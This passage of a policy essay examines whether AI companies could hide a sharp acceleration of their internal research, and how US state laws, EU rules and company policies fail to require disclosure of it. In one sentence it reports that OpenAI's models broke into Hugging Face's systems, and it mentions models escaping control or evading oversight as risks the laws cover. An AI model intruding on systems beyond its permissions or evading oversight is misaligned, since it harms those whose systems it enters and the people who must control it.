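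OpenAI reported in the autumn that people were still central to its research. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in late 2026 a company still needed many people to do AI research, and any of them might notice a fourfold speed-up. But fewer people may be in a position to notice a larger speed-up, because more capable AI both speeds up the research and reduces the number of people it needs.

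People who know about a speed-up may also not feel free to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers published a letter with their own account. Whoever was right, the firings gave their colleagues reason to be more careful. Outside experts can face restrictions too. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

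### Money and customers

AI companies have to keep raising money, which is easier when investors can see a popular product. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives a rough guess that an intelligence explosion might cost anything from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in current money, and the Gorgon natural gas project, at $54 billion. Those investors knew what they would get, though, and the paper acknowledges that the return on a secret AI project is less clear. A company could also keep its best models secret while continuing to earn money from weaker ones.

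The amounts have grown since then. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) mentions a $63 billion debt deal to supply Anthropic with AI chips. Anthropic also sold shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its business and its risks in a prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that the risks included "existential risks to humanity". That warning doesn't help investors estimate how fast research is going.

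Investors may also find out without the public learning much. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought people in the industry and their investors would probably know what was happening, but everyone else could dismiss it as hype until a more credible source confirmed it.

A large speed-up would be harder to hide if training the most powerful systems required learning from millions of conversations with customers, since the company would have to release its latest model to the public. Kokotajlo didn't expect this to be necessary, but said it would be great if he was wrong.

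### Data centres and foreign intelligence

Satellite pictures show the enormous data centres where companies train and run AI systems. But companies are already building them everywhere, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre full of research agents looks very similar to one that serves customers. An outsider could in principle calculate that a company had far more computing power than its products needed, but this would be very hard because it requires knowing how much people use each product and how much computing power each use takes.

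The speed-up might not need new buildings either. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs on better software alone from loops that also need better chip technology or more chip production. The company could run the software loop on the chips it already had. A loop that needed more chip production would be much more visible, since someone would have to build new factories.

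Foreign intelligence agencies may be the hardest to keep the secret from. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out whatever happens. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (The Straits Times, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). The criminal complaint doesn't include a purpose for the recordings, so this may not have been foreign espionage (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that security testers got into the messaging system that Anthropic's staff use for much of their work through flaws in other companies' software.

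A foreign agency that learned about a speed-up would probably keep the information to itself, so the citizens of the company's own country and their representatives would know no more than before. But the agency's discovery would weaken one excuse for not telling them, because a company can't easily claim that its silence protects the country from a rival government that already knows. Kokotajlo makes this point by recalling that Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did.

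All these obstacles take time to work, and a company might not need to keep the secret for long. Journalists have to find sources and analysts have to collect data, so if a company made several years' progress in a few months, outsiders might not discover the speed-up until most of it had happened.

### Why a true warning might sound like hype

A researcher who knows about the fourfold speed-up might tell the public, but *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that people would dismiss a post claiming that AI is massively speeding up research, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI.

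A reader could reasonably doubt a researcher who announces that a company has secretly sped up several-fold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the reader thought there was a 5% chance of this before the announcement. If researchers would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should raise her estimate only to about 14%. If they would say it falsely just 3% of the time, she should raise it to about 61%. The researcher may be completely honest in both cases, but the announcement is weaker evidence when other people have often said the same thing without good reason.

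Companies' own figures have the same problem. Anthropic claimed that its engineers were merging eight times as much code. One reader dismissed this as marketing for the company's coming share sale, in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. Transformer reported in early 2026 that mentioning recursive self-improvement in Washington or Westminster would probably get chuckles and jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called fears about the unreleased models a distraction but also said that the companies would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

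But some politicians took the staff's warnings seriously. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. More than two dozen people gave these warnings, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The forum post's author had predicted that people would more readily believe that AI had caused real harm than that it had sped up research.

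A warning about the speed-up would have neither advantage if only a few people knew and nobody had been hurt yet. One commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the models' research results, records of their work or extensive internal correspondence. The author agreed that such proof made a credible warning somewhat more likely. Releasing it would also be much riskier for the whistleblower than posting an opinion.

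Even a warning that nobody believes gives the people who hear it a reason to suspect the speed-up, so the secret is no longer deep to them by Scheppele's definition. They could ask the company about it or demand an investigation. But if they have good grounds for ignoring such warnings, they are hardly better off than people who heard nothing.

### Gradual progress and competition

In the comments on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, one reader doubted that progress would jump at all, arguing that if research speeds up steadily, outsiders can see the trend and adjust to it. The author replied that steady progress inside a company can still look sudden from outside. Suppose a company releases a model every three months. At the old pace, each model is three months of progress better than the last, but at four times that pace, each is better by what used to be a year of progress.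 The reader answered that slow and predictable acceleration wouldn't feel very sudden, and that a more intelligent model isn't always much more useful.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post similarly argued that everyone knows roughly what AI systems need to improve, such as handling longer tasks, remembering more and making fewer false statements. A company that is three to nine months ahead is probably ahead on those things, so outsiders can already guess much of what it is keeping secret.

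This argument works well for the content of ordinary progress but less well for its pace. Outsiders might correctly predict every improvement but expect each one two years too late. They can also adjust to a trend only if they can see it, and a six-month lag hides the first six months. Even METR's researchers did not expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic.

The same reader of the forum post also expected competition to reduce the value of a lead, because a company gains less from having the best model if cheap models can do most of what expensive ones can. And if only one or two companies could make a sudden leap, governments would know which companies to watch. Epoch AI's four-month gap gives some support to the first point, since free models have followed the best paid ones closely.

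Epoch AI compares models that companies have released, so its comparisons can't show how far ahead an unreleased model is. Competition also gives a company a reason to hide a speed-up, and several companies could speed up at once without any of them announcing it. The author's main reply was that the argument didn't depend on there being only one company. Knowing which companies to watch is useful, but someone still needs access to information from inside them.

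### Silence about the rate, silence about the event, and denial

A company that had sped up fourfold could admit that its research was faster without giving a figure, say nothing about the speed-up, or deny it. The table shows how deep the secret would be in each case, under a broad and a narrow description of it.

| What the company does | Described as "it uses its own AI in research" | Described as "its research pace has jumped several-fold" |
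|---|---|---|
| Says that research is faster, but not by how much | Not a secret | Between shallow and deep |
| Says nothing about the jump | Hardly a secret | Deep |
| Says there has been no large speed-up | Hardly a secret | Deepest, if people believe it |

If a company doesn't disclose the rate, outsiders know what to ask but have very little to base an answer on, so the secret falls between shallow and deep. OpenAI was in roughly this position in 2026, though there is no evidence that it was hiding anything as large as a fourfold speed-up.

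An unannounced jump in the pace of research is a deep secret under the narrow description, because outsiders would have no particular reason to think that the pace had changed. The company could answer that everyone knew it used AI in its research and had unreleased models, but that description omits the jump. A useful description includes whatever would have changed outsiders' decisions, and software companies that thought they had two years to repair their systems would have started sooner if they had known about the jump.

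A large speed-up would be a shallower secret today than in 2025, because people who have read METR's estimate have reason to suspect that a company's pace could rise further. Regular publication also makes a jump harder to hide. OpenAI's two reports showed the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from more than $600 in August to $2,400 in October, at customer prices. People would ask why if OpenAI stopped publishing such figures, but a company that had never published any could stay silent without attracting attention.

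If a company falsely denies a speed-up and people believe it, the secret becomes deeper, and deceiving them is a separate wrong. If people don't believe the denial, the secret stays shallow and they may become more suspicious. Either way, the company has made a public statement that people can hold against it later.

A company might also make a statement that is true but suggests less than the company knows, like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" in August. If the pace had been four times the old one, the same statement would have been a false denial.

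## Whether secrecy about acceleration has been publicly authorised

A company might break no law by keeping a fourfold speed-up in its research secret, even if nobody had ever agreed to the secrecy. Thompson thinks a secret is legitimate only if people can openly debate the rule that allows it, so the company would need a public rule about what it may hide, for how long and from whom. By late 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws on the most powerful AI models, and AI companies had made their own promises. Several of these laws and promises cover models that a company uses only internally, but hardly any cover the pace of its research.

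### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

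Under California's SB 53, the public learns much less about any particular internal model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company must publish a report on a model's risks when it makes the model available to someone outside the company. For internal use, it instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential, and Californians can't get them through public records requests. The office may pass reports of serious incidents and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the internal-use summaries aren't on the list of what it may share.

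The summaries needn't mention acceleration either. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Suppose a company's own systems triple the pace of its research, and its safety staff conclude that the chance of losing control of those systems is still remote. The company could legally report that conclusion without mentioning the pace. A careful assessment would probably mention the pace if it made an accident more likely, but the company writes the assessment itself, and a committee of the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures it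 required.

The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. A company that denied a speed-up would break this rule only if the denial was a statement about such risk, and a company that said nothing wouldn't break it.

Under SB 53, a company that redacts part of a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. These requirements resemble the table of withheld evidence that METR published, and they are the closest thing in the law to a public rule about concealment. But they don't cover facts the company never had to publish, and the company doesn't have to release the full version after the five years.

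California has therefore openly authorised one relevant secret, the content of the internal-use summaries. Legislators passed the exemption in public, and anyone can read or campaign against it, which meets much of Thompson's demand.

It is harder to argue that they also authorised secrecy about acceleration. The dangers they listed were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and they wanted a law to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research and alert policymakers and the public". People who accepted the law on those terms can hardly have meant to let a company hide a several-fold acceleration, and they don't seem to have considered it. The company can fairly say that whatever the law doesn't forbid is legal, but that doesn't show that anybody debated this secrecy and decided to allow it.

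### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law because the legislature amended it to bring the two closer. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states use California's definition of catastrophic risk, so a company could leave the pace of its research out of its summaries there too.

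The states differ in who can see the summaries. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, sends them to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may share them with other parts of the government, which would make any secret in them shallower. From 2028, it must also report to the governor and legislature every year, and it may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets. An official could use the report to warn people in general terms about a large speed-up, but only if someone had told her about it, and the warning might come a year late.

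Illinois relies more on outside auditors. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large company to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor its unredacted documents. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its payment can't depend on the result. This is firmer than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which depended on an invitation. However, the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law, and the law doesn't require the company to disclose its pace. An auditor who came across a fourfold speed-up might have no reason to report it. The company would then publish a redacted version of the report and give the state the same version.

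Illinois law also protects some whistleblowers, but only staff whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents. They can go to state or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who notices that her projects take a quarter of the time they used to probably meets neither condition, so she would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

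In both states the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the laws cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out in more detail what its signatories will do. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper conclude that both probably cover a company's internal systems. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and it treats a model as being on the market once its maker builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover systems that speed up the development of commercial models. These boundaries were still untested when they wrote.

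Companies that sign the Code have to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. They also have to update their safety case when a model changes materially, for example by getting new tools. But the Code requires detailed reports on a model's abilities only when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's procedures. From that, they could learn how the company plans to handle a more capable system, but not whether it already has one.

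### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper published their comparison in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They found the same three gaps in the European rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

The first gap is unclear scope. California and New York require companies to describe how they review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither state's law defines the word. An internal model may go from an experiment to something everyone depends on without anyone deciding to deploy it.

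Compliance checks also come at fixed times, while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company treats each change as too small to matter, it has nothing to report until the next quarterly summary. Acceleration widens this gap because systems change more between summaries.

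Finally, regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and models, but officials would have to know which companies to ask. Its main penalty also applies only when a company releases a system without complying. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the bill's rules with an internal system for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system. Freedom of information requests have the same problem with deep secrets. Registration helps only a little. New York and Illinois make large companies give their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and Illinois will publish a list of the companies, but they don't have to list their models.

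Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does instead of what the company calls it, and that regulators could see the data behind the summaries. They note that American nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. A duty to report research pace would avoid some of these difficulties, because a company would have to estimate how fast its best models were improving, whatever it used them for, without deciding whether a system counted as deployed.

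### What the companies have promised

The companies' own policies come closer to the subject than the laws do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, has provided for published risk reports since a rewrite in February 2026. The August report's "not yet by a factor of 2" is a public statement about acceleration made while the acceleration was still going on. But Anthropic decides how precise to be and what to black out, and it can change the policy. In the February rewrite, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

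The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement among the dangers the company tracks. It publicly names a fivefold speed-up as one sign of the highest level, critical, if a model produces a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. But after four months at that pace, the company would have made twenty months' progress at the old one. OpenAI also promises in the framework to publish results for major deployments, but a purely internal model would not trigger that promise. OpenAI voluntarily published its figures on its agents' work.

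In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and other news reports, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is not enforceable. An auditor might well notice a large speed-up, but none of those three commitments requires telling the public about it.

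### A rule that only the companies can read

The federal government also has a framework for reviewing the security risks of leading AI models before companies release them. The framework is voluntary and the government isn't publishing it, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, know the details. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, objected that the government's evaluations aren't public either, so people "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" that companies have to meet. She said people also couldn't see who was helping to write the framework.

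Citizens can read the state laws and complain that they omit acceleration, but they can't tell whether the framework omits it too. It might require companies to report their pace or expressly allow them to keep quiet about it, and in either case people outside would have no basis for objecting. Because the framework's existence is public, its contents are only a shallow secret, but Thompson's demand concerns what the rule allows.

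Governments sometimes have good reason to keep a test secret so that people can't prepare for it, but that reason is weak here because the companies being tested have read the framework. Publishing the exact hacking tests might help a foreign attacker, but the government could leave those out and still publish what kinds of risk it reviews, who sees the results and what happens if a model fails.

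### Whether anyone would hear in time

The table scores each arrangement by whether outsiders would learn that a large speed-up might be under way before it was over.

| Arrangement | Who learns about internal use | What the public gets | Would it give notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A few staff at the Office of Emergency Services | The company's general framework | No |
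| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A state office, which may tell other agencies | The framework, and a yearly report from 2028 | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | A state agency, and an auditor from 2028 | From 2028, the framework and a redacted audit | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Regulators, mostly in general terms | Little about internal models | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Whoever reads its risk reports | A redacted report | Partly, as in August 2026 |
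| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own staff | Results for major deployments | No |
| White House accord | An auditor and a board committee | No promise of publication | No |
| Federal pre-release review | The government and participating companies | Nothing | Nobody outside can tell |

Only Anthropic's policy scores better than "probably not", and Anthropic could withdraw it. No public rule sets a deadline for companies to disclose a speed-up. The laws authorise some secrecy about the risks of internal use, but secrecy about acceleration continues because nobody has made a rule about it.

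### A specimen notice

A rule could require companies to reveal that their research had sped up, and by how much, without revealing how. A notice under such a rule might look like this:

> Between January and June, our AI research moved at about three times its average pace in 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from two to four. We think our own AI systems account for most of the increase. Our best internal model is five months newer than the best one we sell. At our 2025 pace, that progress would have taken about fifteen months. We expect to go at least this fast for the next three months. An outside evaluator has seen our evidence and agrees with these figures. We are withholding our research methods, the design of our models and the amount of computing power we use, because they would help competitors and thieves. We will publish new figures on 1 October, or within two weeks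 if our pace changes by half.

This disclosure gives people enough to act on. Software companies that expected a dangerous hacking model in two years would know to prepare for one in eight months. The disclosure includes the gap between the internal and public models because pace alone doesn't show how much progress the company is hiding. It also lists what the company has withheld, so that readers know what else they could ask for.

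How soon the company discloses a speed-up also matters. If it published only every three months and its pace quadrupled, up to a year's progress at the old pace could go undisclosed before the next notice. With a two-week limit, that would fall to about two months' worth, provided the company noticed the jump promptly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, making a similar argument about breakthrough abilities. He thinks companies should disclose them soon after noticing them, so that the public has longer to prepare.

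A rule would also have to require companies to measure their pace, since a company that never estimated it would have nothing to put in the notice. Judging by METR's work at Anthropic, the minimum would be to run the same tests on each new internal model and publish how fast the scores are rising. The result would be as rough as METR's, or rougher for a company with less data, but it would still reveal a large jump.

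### The case against even this much

The most serious objection is that the notice would make rivals go faster. They would learn that there was something to look for, and they might take fewer precautions in order to catch up. If OpenAI had heard, while it was pausing some of its training in summer 2026, that another company was moving four times as fast as before, it might have resumed sooner.

The harm disclosure could do depends largely on whether rivals are already racing as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo believes. Disclosure would change little if money, chips and talent limit them, but it could do real damage if they are holding back voluntarily. Secrecy may not prevent that damage, because companies that can't see each other's progress may assume the worst. Governments also can't coordinate a slowdown if they don't know how fast companies are going.

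Anthropic's behaviour suggests that publishing a rough figure is less harmful than this objection implies. The company cut details from METR's report partly to avoid helping rivals, yet it let METR publish the 2x estimate. Anthropic was presumably best placed to judge how much its rivals could learn from that number. The objection is stronger for a sudden, unexpected jump. In that case, the rule could let a company report a range, such as "between three and six times", which would inform the public nearly as well while giving rivals less information.

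Thieves might also use the notice to choose a target. Kwon and Casper point out that the best internal models are very valuable to steal, while competition discourages companies from paying for the security they need. A foreign intelligence service with limited staff would want to know which company was furthest ahead. The notice wouldn't show the service how to get in, though, and a capable one may already know. If a company is too poorly protected to safely admit that it has a powerful system, the system is in danger with or without the notice. Poor security might justify a short delay in publishing the notice while the company improves its protection, as long as a regulator knows about the delay and sets an end date.

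Finally, people might dismiss the notice as marketing, as one reader did with Anthropic's figure for merged code. Wildeford complains that the companies "do the homework and grade the homework", and the same complaint would apply to a notice that nobody had checked. An outside evaluator would help, particularly one the company couldn't choose or fire. It would also help if every large company had to publish the same figure on the same dates. Most notices would then be unremarkable, and a sudden rise would be more believable because the company hadn't chosen when to announce it.

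A commenter on Transformer's article was tired of hearing that "we need transparency" and asked for mechanisms that would work without leaking secrets to other companies or hostile states. The specimen notice is one attempt at such a mechanism, but nobody has tried it, so how rivals would respond is unknown.

### Telling only the government

If publishing the notice seems too risky, a company could send it only to a government body. Pozen would consider the secret somewhat shallower, but only if the officials could effectively challenge the company. An office with technical staff, access to the company's data and the authority to tell legislators could do so. A few emergency officials in California who read a summary, can't check it and have no clear power to pass it on provide little oversight. Officials might also start keeping the secret on the company's behalf, as Kokotajlo fears the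 White House would.

A private report by itself changes nothing for anyone else. The speed-up would become a shallower secret to the software companies only if a public law required the reports, because those companies would then know that a figure existed and who had it.

The law could also require the office to announce each quarter whether any company had reported a pace above a fixed threshold, say three times its 2025 average, without naming the company. Hospitals and software companies would then have a warning, and rivals would learn less than they would from a published notice. There are so few large AI companies that people would soon start guessing which one it was, but they would at least know that a speed-up had happened.
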